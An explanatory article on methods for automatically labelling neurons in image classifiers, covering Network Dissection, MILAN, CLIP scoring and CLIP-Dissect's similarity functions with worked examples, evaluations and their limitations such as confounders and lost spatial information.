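# Labelling neurons in vision networks with CLIP and free-text descriptions

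## Neurons, activation maps and CLIP

A vision network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another, starting from the pixels of an image. To understand what happens inside the network, researchers often study one neuron at a time and try to label it with a word or phrase for the image content it responds to, such as "dog snout", "stripes" or "carton". A single network can hold thousands of neurons, so since 2017 researchers have built methods that produce these labels automatically. Several recent methods use CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. In their basic form, these methods find the images on which a neuron is most active, use CLIP to score candidate texts against those images, and keep the text with the best score.

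The recipe has a weak point. Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, and suppose that in the available photographs cats often sit in the cartons. The most active images are then full of cats, and "cat" may well outscore "carton". The cat is a confounder: it often appears when the neuron is active, but it does not cause the activation. (The carton neuron is an invented example.)

### From a channel to one number per image

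Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter yields one value per position. The grid of values from one filter is called a channel. "Neuron" usually means the whole channel rather than a single value in it, and *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) follows this convention. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that takes the network's input and returns a single number.

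A neuron's activation map is the grid of values it produces for one image. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the last convolutional block has 2,048 channels, and each produces a 7 by 7 map (49 values) for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A carton in the lower left of the photograph raises the values in the lower left of the carton neuron's map. The correspondence is loose because each value depends on a patch of the image, called its receptive field, that is much larger than one forty-ninth of the image.

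Ranking images by how strongly they activate a neuron requires reducing each activation map to a single number. Oikarinen and Weng take the mean over all positions and note that any other summary would work. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced evaluation of labelling methods, also uses the mean for ResNet-50. The maximum is the obvious alternative, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose a photograph of a small carton gives the value 10 in four cells and 0 in the other 45. Its mean is 40/49, about 0.82, and its maximum is 10. If a second photograph gives 1 in every cell, its mean and maximum are both 1, so it ranks above the first by mean but far below it by maximum.

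The images that researchers run through the network for this purpose form the probing set, and the ones with the highest summary values are the neuron's top-activating images. These can only come from the probing set, so if every carton in the set has a cat inside, the top-activating images can't include an empty carton.

Some of the later evidence concerns sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single visual concept, and they label features the same way they label neurons.

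### Network Dissection

The starting point for automatic labelling is a method that needs no language model at all. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each neuron as if it were a crude tool for outlining objects, and asked which concept it outlined best. For this they assembled Broden, a probing set that merges several existing collections in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each thing. Broden covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes and 234 object parts, along with some materials, textures and colours. (Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned the colours.)

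The procedure first collects a neuron's activation maps over the entire set and finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of all the values exceed. This is one threshold for the whole set, not one per image, so in most photographs a selective neuron has no active region at all. Next the method enlarges each map to the resolution of the concept masks by smooth interpolation and keeps the pixels at or above $T_k$. Call this region $M_k(x)$ for image $x$, and call the mask for concept $c$ in the same image $L_c(x)$. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

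$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images with at least one label of the concept's type. Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector for the concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score.

In one example image, the carton neuron's active region covers 200 pixels, the mask for "carton" covers 300, and the two share 100. The union is 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25, well above the cut-off. If a cat is sitting in the carton, and its mask covers 250 pixels but shares only 10 with the active region, the IoU for "cat" is 10/440, or about 0.02. "Cat" falls below the cut-off even though the cat is in the image, because its mask barely overlaps the active region.

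A cut-off of 0.04 looks very lenient partly because the active region is set to roughly 0.5% of all pixels. If sky filled a fifth of the pixels, a neuron active only on sky could score no more than about 0.5/20 = 0.025. A neuron therefore scores lower for covering only part of a concept, as well as for covering the wrong thing. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network appears to have, but the ordering of the networks stays stable.

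Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with people. Raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, for neurons of AlexNet (an early convolutional classifier), and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. The comparison covered only neurons for which raters had already endorsed a human-written label. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the Network Dissection labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, a gap that Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having few low-level textures and colours. Some disagreements are not clearly errors. For one neuron, the method gave "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

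People must mark the pixels of every concept before the method can use it as a label, so a neuron that detects something absent from Broden scores badly. If nobody has outlined cartons, a carton neuron may be labelled "box" or get no label. A later version takes its masks from a segmentation model instead of from people, but, as Oikarinen and Weng point out, that model itself needs dense labels for training, and the vocabulary is still limited to what it was trained on.

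### MILAN: descriptions in place of a list

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduced MILAN, which generates a description of each neuron instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. MILAN represents a neuron by its 15 top-activating images, each with a mask over the region where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. It then describes what those regions have in common.

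Ordinary captioning data would not do for this, because an ordinary caption describes a whole scene in a single image. So the team showed such sets of regions to people and asked what the regions shared. They covered about 20,000 units from seven networks, with three annotators for each unit, which makes some 60,000 descriptions. On these they trained two models. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ to the set of regions $E$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron whatever. MILAN takes the 50 descriptions left at the end of a search for likely captions and picks the one that maximises

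$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

The subtraction penalizes phrases that people write about everything. "Objects" may be a likely description of the carton regions, but it is also likely for most other regions, so the subtraction lowers its score more than that of "cardboard boxes". The penalty has a weight of only 0.2 because at full strength it also removes common words such as "the" and produces broken sentences.

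To test the method, Hernandez and colleagues held out one network at a time and measured the agreement between generated and human descriptions with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of object photographs, MILAN scored 0.35 and Network Dissection 0.25. Without the subtraction, which penalises generic phrases, the same captioner scored 0.27, so the subtraction accounted for most of the gain on that network. On a ResNet trained on scene photographs, it added only 0.01. They call the test a sanity check and do not offer it as proof that the descriptions are reliable. The people saw the same highlighted regions as MILAN, so they could also mistake a confounder for the cause of a neuron's activation.

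MILAN sometimes gave unfamiliar content a plainly wrong name, as when it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. In other cases it ignored the highlighted region and described the surroundings, even though the mask was part of its input. Nobody has to outline concepts any more, but the captioner still depends on tens of thousands of human descriptions and may do poorly on images unlike the ones the annotators saw.

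### How CLIP scores a text against an image

CLIP offers a way to do without both kinds of annotation. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied each. They trained two networks side by side, an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which ends in a vector (an embedding) of the same length. The closeness of an image $x$ and a text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $I(x)$ and $T(t)$:

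$$s(x,t) = \frac{I(x) \cdot T(t)}{\|I(x)\|\,\|T(t)\|}$$

This cosine is the CLIP score.

Training uses batches of $N$ image-text pairs. Each batch has $N \times N$ possible pairings of an image with a text, of which $N$ are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct pairings and lowers that of the other $N^2 - N$. The loss is the average of two classification losses, one for picking each image's text from the batch and one for picking each text's image. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step compares 32,768 correct pairings with more than a billion incorrect ones. They first tried predicting the words of each caption, but found that matching whole texts to images used computing far more efficiently.

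After training, the two encoders can classify images into any categories the user writes down. The user embeds the image and each candidate text, then sorts the texts by CLIP score. To get probabilities, the user multiplies the scores by a learned scale factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies a softmax (exponentiate each value, then divide by the sum). Suppose a photograph of a cat in a carton scores 0.30 with "a cat" and 0.28 with "a carton". At a scale of 100, the gap of 0.02 becomes a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so "a cat" gets 88% and "a carton" 12%. Adding "a cat in a carton", which scores 0.33, lowers the probability of "a cat" to about 5%, even though its cosine similarity to the image is still 0.30. The probabilities only compare the texts on the list, so the top text may describe the image poorly if the list contains no good description.

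CLIP works well as a classifier, reaching 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. Its accuracy depends somewhat on how the labels are worded. Single words are rare as captions on the web, and putting the class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. A class name alone can also be ambiguous, such as "crane", which in ImageNet can mean the machine or the bird. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at some tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects.

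For labelling neurons, the most important property of a CLIP score is that it compares a whole image with a whole text. The training objective doesn't directly tie words to particular parts of the picture, and the score doesn't depend on the neuron. Network Dissection could reject "cat" because the cat's pixels lay outside the active region. A CLIP score for the full photograph doesn't take that region into account, and it may favour "cat" because a caption writer would probably mention the cat first. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect still builds its labels from whole-image scores. The major benefit is that the probing images need no concept labels and any text can be a candidate.

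### What it means to label a neuron "carton"

Labelling a neuron means making a claim about it, and that claim is often vague. Oikarinen and colleagues propose that a neuron's explanation should approximate the function from inputs to activations, so that a reader can predict which images activate the neuron strongly and which do not.

A good label also shouldn't fit the images on which the neuron is inactive. In the paper's example, a neuron is active on pets, and the probing set has six images (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo). The neuron is active on the first three. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three, so a rater who sees only those images would give both labels a perfect score. Over all six images, the IoU is 1 for "pet" but 3/6 = 0.5 for "animal", because "animal" also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, on which the neuron is inactive.

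But even a label that predicts activity across the whole probing set can be read in two ways. "Carton" could mean that cartons appear in the images that activate the neuron, or that cartons cause the activation, so that removing the carton from a photograph would lower it. If cartons cause the activation but always appear with cats in the probing set, and cats with cartons, then "cat" and "carton" are equally true as claims about co-occurrence. Only "carton" is true as a causal claim, because removing the cat would leave the activation unchanged. Top-activating images directly support claims about co-occurrence, but they support causal claims only to the extent that the probing set varies one thing without the other. Radford and colleagues describe the same difficulty in learning a category from a handful of pictures, because a single image contains many concepts and is consistent with many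 hypotheses.

The active region often helps to identify what a neuron responds to, and it settled the matter for the cat in the worked example, but it cannot separate properties that occupy the same pixels. If the region covers a carton, the neuron could be responding to the carton, its brown colour, its rectangular shape or the cardboard. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show sparse autoencoder features that are active on nearly the same images and regions, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. They also tested how well a language model could guess which of two similar images activated a feature more, given different kinds of evidence. Chance was 50%. On bird photographs, for features of the vision model DINOv3, a text description alone gave 62.8% and top-activating images with their regions gave 66.3%. Adding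 images with low activation raised this to 73.0%, and adding reconstructions of the image with the feature turned down and up raised it to 74.8%, so the top images evidently left out a good deal of what distinguishes a feature.

The region can also be in the wrong place. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets them all exchange information, so the most active patch may not be the one that caused the activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations back to the input and found a feature they named "Despair" that was most active on a patch of empty background but was caused by spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They reviewed the first 100 features of each layer by hand and judged about 14% to be displaced in this way at layer 22, the worst layer, and far fewer in the early layers. They concede that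 this judgement is subjective. They also ran an insertion test, starting with a blank image and pasting in patches of the original in order of supposed importance. The patches that the tracing ranked highest restored the activation better than the patches where the feature was most active.

Objects outside the active region can be part of the cause of a neuron's activation rather than confounders. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron in a convolutional scene classifier that is active on patches of grass near animals and inactive on grass without animals. Its active region covers the grass but not the animals, so a method that discards everything outside that region would label the neuron "grass" and wrongly imply that it is active on grass without animals.

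The causal reading covers what activates a neuron but not how the network uses that activation. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) separates studies that change the input and observe the neuron from studies that change the neuron and observe the output. Bau and colleagues took the second approach in a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), switching units on and off during processing. The two approaches can give different answers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined neuron labels for the language model GPT-2 XL, chosen from those with the highest confidence scores. The labels predicted activations moderately well, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, but when the team intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the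 neurons carried the named concepts through to the model's output. A neuron could therefore be correctly labelled "carton" on the causal reading even if the classifier did not use it to recognise cartons.

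## Scoring a list of descriptions against whole images

Oikarinen and Weng presented CLIP-Dissect at ICLR 2023, and researchers still use it. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, uses it with the original scoring rule. CLIP-Dissect takes the network under study, a probing set of $N$ images, and a candidate list of $M$ words or phrases. The list need not match the images, so a user can replace either one without changing the other.

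### The score matrix and the activation vector

The first step doesn't involve the network at all. CLIP embeds every probing image $x_i$ and every candidate $t_m$, and the inner products of the embeddings fill an $N \times M$ matrix:

$$P_{i,m} = I(x_i) \cdot T(t_m)$$

In Oikarinen and Weng's released code, every embedding has length 1, so each entry of $P$ is a CLIP score. The code passes CLIP the bare word ("carton"), without the "A photo of a" template that raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. A typical run uses a list of 20,000 common English words and about 113,000 images, which come from ImageNet's validation set and Broden. The matrix has more than two billion entries, but CLIP processes each image and each word only once, and the same matrix works for every neuron.

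Next, the images go through the network, and the method averages each activation map $A_k(x_i)$ over its positions. The averages form the neuron's activation vector:

$$q_k = \big[\,\overline{A_k(x_1)},\ \ldots,\ \overline{A_k(x_N)}\,\big]$$

The neuron and each candidate are now both lists of $N$ numbers, one per image: $q_k$ for the neuron and the column $P_{:,m}$ for the candidate $t_m$. The last step compares $q_k$ with every column and picks the candidate whose column is most similar:

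$$\text{label}_k = \arg\max_m\ \mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k; P)$$

The quality of the labels depends heavily on the function sim, and Oikarinen and Weng tested four versions of it.

### Cosine similarity and rank reorder

The obvious choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\cos} = \frac{P_{:,m} \cdot q_k}{\|P_{:,m}\|\,\|q_k\|}$$

Cosine similarity does badly, and Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to images on which the neuron is barely active. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on one image and 0 on nine others. "Carton" has a CLIP score of 0.30 on the active image and 0.20 on the rest, so its cosine is $0.30/\sqrt{0.30^2 + 9 \times 0.20^2} \approx 0.45$. An unrelated word has a score of 0.18 on the active image and 0.10 on the rest, so its cosine is $0.18/\sqrt{0.18^2 + 9 \times 0.10^2} \approx 0.51$. The unrelated word gets the higher cosine,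 although it fits the active image much worse, because its scores on the nine inactive images are low.

Rank reorder compares orderings instead. It takes the neuron's activations and reassigns them according to the candidate's CLIP scores: the image with the highest CLIP score gets the largest activation, the next image gets the next largest, and so on. The result is a reordered vector $q'_k$, and the similarity is

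$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{rank}} = -\|q'_k - q_k\|_p$$

If three images have activations (9, 5, 1) and a word's CLIP scores on them are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), reordering the activations to match the word's ranking gives (5, 9, 1). With $p = 3$, the value that Oikarinen and Weng used, the similarity is $-(4^3 + 4^3)^{1/3} \approx -5.0$. A word that ranks the images exactly as the neuron does gets 0, the maximum. Oikarinen and Weng apply the function only to the top 5% of images for each neuron.

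Order alone can't distinguish a word that fits the images well from one that fits them all poorly but ranks them in the right order. The released code partly corrects for this by dividing the error by the square root of the word's average CLIP score on those images.

### WPMI

The remaining two functions treat CLIP as a classifier. A softmax over the whole candidate list turns the CLIP scores for one image into probabilities:

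$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{a P_{i,m}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{a P_{i,j}}}$$

The scale $a$ sets how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. At a scale of 100, a score gap of 0.02 makes one probability 7.4 times the other. Oikarinen and Weng set $a = 2$ here, which reduces that ratio to 1.04. At that setting no single image can determine the label, which depends instead on small differences added up over many images.

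Weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI, takes the neuron's top-activating images $B_k$ (the top 28 in the experiments) and asks how probable it is that a candidate describes all of them:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{WPMI}} = \log p(t_m \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t_m), \qquad p(t_m \mid B_k) = \prod_{x_i \in B_k} p(t_m \mid x_i)$$

The prior $p(t_m)$ is the probability that the candidate describes the top images of an arbitrary neuron. The method estimates it by averaging $p(t_m \mid B_j)$ over every neuron $j$ in the same layer. MILAN's scoring rule has the same form, but MILAN needs two trained models to supply the probabilities, whereas CLIP-Dissect computes both terms from $P$.

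Suppose a neuron has three active images. CLIP gives "spider" probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 on them, and "spider web" 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Both sets of numbers add up to 1.2, so an average would leave the two labels tied. The products are

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.03, \qquad 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.06.$$

"Spider web" wins because it is plausible for every image, while "spider" nearly fails on the third.

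Suppose we add priors of 0.02 for "spider" and 0.01 for "spider web", with $\lambda = 1$. Subtracting the log of the prior is the same as dividing by the prior inside the log, so "spider" gets $\log(0.03/0.02) \approx 0.41$ and "spider web" gets $\log(0.06/0.01) \approx 1.79$. The prior widens the lead because "spider web" is the rarer description in this layer.

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much that rarity counts. At $\lambda = 0$ only the fit to the images matters, so words that fit nearly any photograph do well. At $\lambda = 1$ the score measures how much better a word fits this neuron than it fits the layer's neurons on average. Changing $\lambda$ can change which word wins. If the prior for "spider web" were 0.05 instead of 0.01, "spider" would win at $\lambda = 1$, by 0.41 to 0.18, but "spider web" would still win at $\lambda = 0.6$, the value in the WPMI experiments, by −1.02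 to −1.16. Because the prior is an average over the layer's neurons, a neuron's label also depends partly on which other neurons are in its layer.

In the product, each image's softmax denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Without the prior, WPMI therefore ranks candidates by their total CLIP score over the top images, whatever the value of $a$.

### SoftWPMI

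WPMI needs a fixed number of top images, but some neurons respond to something common in the probing set and others to something rare. SoftWPMI replaces the hard cut-off with a weight $w_i$, the probability that image $x_i$ belongs in the neuron's set. Averaging over the two cases, in or out, gives each image the factor $w_i\,p(t_m \mid x_i) + (1 - w_i)$. If the images' memberships are independent, the factors multiply, and the score is

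$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{i} \log\big(1 + w_i\,(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

with the prior averaged over the layer as before. An image with $w_i = 0$ contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect, and if every weight is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to WPMI. Oikarinen and Weng let the weight fall in a straight line from 0.998 for the most active image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to zero for all others. They use $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$.

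These weights limit how much one bad image can lower a word's score. At a weight of 0.97, the factor can't drop below 0.03, even if CLIP gives the word zero probability. If the three images in the spider example have weights 0.998, 0.984 and 0.97, the products become about 0.039 for "spider" and 0.064 for "spider web". "Spider web" still ranks first, but its lead is smaller than before.

With a long candidate list, however, SoftWPMI favours words that fit the few most active images over words that fit all of them fairly well. With 20,000 words the average probability is 1/20,000, and at $a = 10$ a word that scores 0.2 above a typical word gets only about 7.4 times that, or 0.0004. The factor for the most active image is then $0.002 + 0.998p$, which is mostly the constant 0.002. For the hundredth image the constant is 0.03, so the same small probability makes a much smaller relative difference.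 In effect, a word's fit to the most active image counts about 15 times as much as its fit to the hundredth. Dividing all six probabilities in the spider example by 1,000 brings them near the range that a long list produces. "Spider" then beats "spider web" by about 12%, because it fits the top image best. Under WPMI "spider web" would still lead by a factor of two.

### Comparing the four functions

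To compare the functions, Oikarinen and Weng needed neurons whose correct labels they already knew. They used the 1,000 neurons in the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, because each one corresponds to a class and the class name is its correct label. They labelled these neurons using four probing sets, one of which was the training set of CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. To measure accuracy, they used the 1,000 class names as the candidate list and counted only exact matches as correct. In a second test, they used the 20,000 common words as the list and a sentence-embedding model to measure how close in meaning each chosen word was to the class name.

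| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet validation | ImageNet + Broden | Average accuracy | Average closeness in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 0.258 |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 68.4% | 0.426 |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 61.2% | 0.448 |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 76.8% | 0.453 |

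SoftWPMI has the best average on both measures. On average, it is much more accurate than WPMI but only slightly better in closeness of meaning, where WPMI is slightly ahead when the probing set includes ImageNet photographs. The soft weights may help most when there are few good examples. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so at least half of the 100 images SoftWPMI uses for a class neuron come from other classes, but it still finds the right name 95% of the time.

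The comparison may favour WPMI, because Oikarinen and Weng chose the WPMI settings that gave the best results on final-layer neurons of ResNet-50, and the table reports results on those same neurons. But cosine similarity falls too far behind for tuning to explain the gap.

Later work supports the view that inactive images distort the cosine. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) trains a layer so that each neuron matches a chosen concept, which requires a similarity function that gradient descent can optimise. The function standardises both lists of numbers to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry and takes the cosine. Cubing makes the high activations dominate. The paper reports that this version still performs very well at describing neurons. In the ten-image example, centring also removes the unrelated word's advantage, but it leaves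 the two words tied.

The ranking of the similarity functions also depends on where the concept scores come from. Oikarinen and colleagues' 2025 comparison of evaluation metrics tested how reliably each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones on neurons with known functions. Plain cosine got 0.867 out of 1, close behind correlation at 0.877, and WPMI got 0.800. Cosine probably does better here than with CLIP scores because many of the tests used true concept labels, which are exactly zero wherever the concept is absent, while raw CLIP scores stay well above zero for almost any pairing of image and word.

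In the same comparison, WPMI was borderline at penalizing labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues marked each neuron's correct concept as present on random extra images until it was twice as common, which should lower its score. Averaged over their test settings, the WPMI score fell noticeably for only 59% of neurons, and whether WPMI passed depended on its own settings. A broad label fits the top images as well as the correct one does, so only the prior can lower its score.

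### How well the labels fit

The most direct comparison with Network Dissection uses a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. Broden's labels include the exact names of 267 of these classes, so Oikarinen and Weng could give both methods the same images and candidate list. CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 155 of the 267 corresponding neurons (58.05%) and Network Dissection for 117 (43.82%). CLIP-Dissect did this without the human annotations that Network Dissection had for every image. The two methods scored closer together on how similar their labels were in meaning to the class names, at 0.70 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.67 for Network Dissection, so many of the wrong labels must have been close to the right ones.

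On the ImageNet ResNet-50, whose class names are mostly missing from Broden, CLIP-Dissect's labels scored an average of 0.53 for closeness in meaning, against 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. Part of that lead comes from the inputs, because CLIP-Dissect's score drops to 0.39 with Broden as the probing set and also falls with a shorter candidate list.

The method can name things that appear in none of its probing images. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but when it was the probing set, CLIP-Dissect still labelled 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons with the correct breed and 22 of 59 bird neurons with the correct species. It identified heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because the network and CLIP both score the same dolphins as slightly heron-like. A label can therefore name something that no top-activating image shows, and a hidden neuron has no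 class name to confirm the label.

Labels for final-layer neurons are easy to check, since training makes each neuron stand for a named class. For hidden layers, Oikarinen and Weng relied on human judgement. Two evaluators looked at the ten top-activating images for each of 500 randomly chosen neurons, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. They scored whether the label matched as yes (1 point), maybe (0.5) or no (0). The average was 0.655, which the paper describes as a good match for 65.5% of neurons, but the share of "yes" answers could be lower because "maybe" answers also count towards the average. The layer averages ranged from 0.41 for the fourth of the five layers in the ResNet-18 to 0.815 for the first layer of the ResNet-50. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons and opposite answers, one "yes" and one "no", for only 2.4%.

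A larger crowdsourced study found similar but less favourable results. Three raters per neuron scored the labels of up to 200 neurons per layer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The average was 3.57, between neutral and agreement. Labels drawn at random from the candidate list averaged 2.61, so the method does clearly better than chance, but raters also scored random labels fairly generously.

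Both studies showed people only the ten images that activated each neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng also looked at lower-ranked images for some of the most interpretable neurons. The labels still suited images from the top 0.1%, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the label, except for simple properties such as colours. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the probing set may have too few good examples of the more specific concepts.

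Oikarinen and Weng ran one test of the labels that needed no human raters. For each image, they took the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the predicted class, and guessed the class from that neuron's label alone. CLIP-Dissect's labels gave the right class for 10.28% of images, Network Dissection's for 3.36% and MILAN's for 2.31%. The low figures are unsurprising, because the top-contributing neuron often represents something other than the class.

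CLIP-Dissect's speed is easier to establish. It labelled all of the nearly 4,000 neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds on one graphics processor. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours. CLIP-Dissect spends most of its time running the images through the two networks once. After that, SoftWPMI needs only 100 rows of $P$ for each neuron.

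### What the average discards

Averaging the activation map discards where the neuron was active. If a photograph shows a cat in a carton, four active cells give the same average whether they lie over the cardboard, the cat or the wall behind them. CLIP also scores the photograph as a whole, so neither $P$ nor $q_k$ contains anything that could link the activation to the carton rather than the cat. Oikarinen and Weng name this loss of spatial information as the method's main limitation.

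Suppose each of the carton neuron's 28 top images shows a cat in a carton, and CLIP gives "a cat" 0.30 and "a carton" 0.28 every time. With WPMI at $a = 2$, the cat leads by $2 \times 28 \times 0.02 = 1.12$ before the prior is applied. At $\lambda = 0.6$, "carton" can overtake it only if the prior for "cat" is more than about 6.5 times the prior for "carton". That could happen in a layer where many other neurons also have cats in their top images. The correct label would then be partly luck, since it would depend on the rest of the layer and not on what this neuron responds to. Errors of this kind occur in practice. For example, CLIP-Dissect labelled a first-layer neuron "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes.

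### Vision transformers and neurons left without a label

CLIP-Dissect always returns a best match, even for a neuron with no simple description. The similarity score can be used to filter out these neurons. Oikarinen and Weng chose a SoftWPMI cut-off of 0.16, the lowest score above which their evaluators' ratings averaged at least 0.75. Ratings for neurons at or below the cut-off averaged 0.53. By this standard, 69.7% of neurons in the ResNet-18 and 77.8% in the ResNet-50 count as interpretable.

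*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to vision transformers. It labelled 768 neurons in each of the 12 blocks of four models: a supervised classifier, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and CLIP's own image encoder. Transformers have no channel maps to average, so for these models the released code reads a neuron's value only at the first token, an extra position that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The paper reports only minor changes to the code, so its activation vectors probably lack location information from the start.

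They replaced the original cut-off of 0.16 with each layer's mean score, because scores depend on the probing set and the candidate list. A neuron kept its label only if its score exceeded that mean, which was about 0.17 for three of the models and about 0.21 for DINOv2. On average, 309 to 331 neurons per layer kept their labels, a little over 40%.

This rule makes layers easy to compare, since each contributes about the same number of labels. But it can't show that one layer is more interpretable than another, because even a layer of nearly meaningless neurons would have some that score above the layer's mean. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge this and note that with a fixed threshold, DINOv2 would have noticeably more concepts than the other models, although the pattern of categories would stay the same.

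Colours are the largest category of label in the first layers, textures and materials are prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominate the late ones. The early layers have fewer than 100 different labels each, and the late layers have about twice as many. In the first layer of the supervised model, 19 neurons are labelled "green". ResNet-50 shows broadly the same progression, but there the small receptive fields of the early layers impose it. A transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first block, so its layers didn't have to follow this progression.

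A separate measurement that uses no labels supports the finding. Dorszewski and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings of visual complexity to score each neuron's five top-activating images. The average score rose through the layers in three of the four vision models. In the fourth, DINOv2, it peaked in the middle, dipped, and rose again at the end.

Fine-tuning three of the transformers to recognise bird species or types of blood cell reduced the number of different labels in the late layers. In the blood-cell models, the labels shifted towards colours and textures, as expected for a task that depends on colour and shape. In the bird models, the share of colour labels also grew, but the share in the category that includes birds barely grew.

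The threshold removes weak matches, but it doesn't guarantee sensible labels. Of the 20,000 candidate words, 1,450 remained as a label for at least one neuron. They include "itinerary", "adorable", "fujifilm", "slashdot" and "aaa". Dorszewski and colleagues sorted such words into categories for abstract terms, names and unknowns, and left those categories out of the detailed analysis. Each category covered under 5% of the labelled neurons in any layer.

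## Where the candidate descriptions come from

CLIP scores how well texts match images but doesn't generate text, so the candidate labels have to be supplied to it. CLIP-Dissect, for example, could label neurons "slashdot" and "aaa" only because those strings were on its candidate list. Researchers call this labelling open-set because any text can be a candidate and nobody has to annotate images for it. But each run uses a finite list, and a neuron whose concept is missing from it gets the best-scoring text on the list instead.

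Suppose the carton neuron's top-activating images have average CLIP scores of 0.31 with "cardboard box", 0.30 with "cat" and 0.27 with "packaging". Ignoring priors, the neuron is labelled "cardboard box". If that description is missing from the list, the label becomes "cat", even though the neuron and the images are the same.

### Common words, mined phrases and clinical terms

CLIP-Dissect usually uses the 20,000 most common English words, a list that is easy to obtain and isn't tied to any dataset. But many common words don't name anything a photograph can show, and the list excludes phrases such as "cardboard box". Oikarinen and Weng tried to form phrases by joining words. For each neuron, they took the 100 highest-scoring words and searched over pairs of them, which gives 4,950 pairs (ignoring order) instead of the 200 million or so from the full list. They call the first results promising,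 but the search is still slow and inconsistent. It also can't find a good phrase whose separate words score badly.

*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025), a CLIP-based method that also uses the location of a neuron's activity, draws its candidates from text that people wrote about pictures and objects. The list contains nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives of up to four words, taken from product data and from the captions of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It has over 190,000 candidates, from colours and textures to scenes and actions. These are more likely to be visual than the words on a frequency list, but they still reflect what sellers and caption writers choose to mention.

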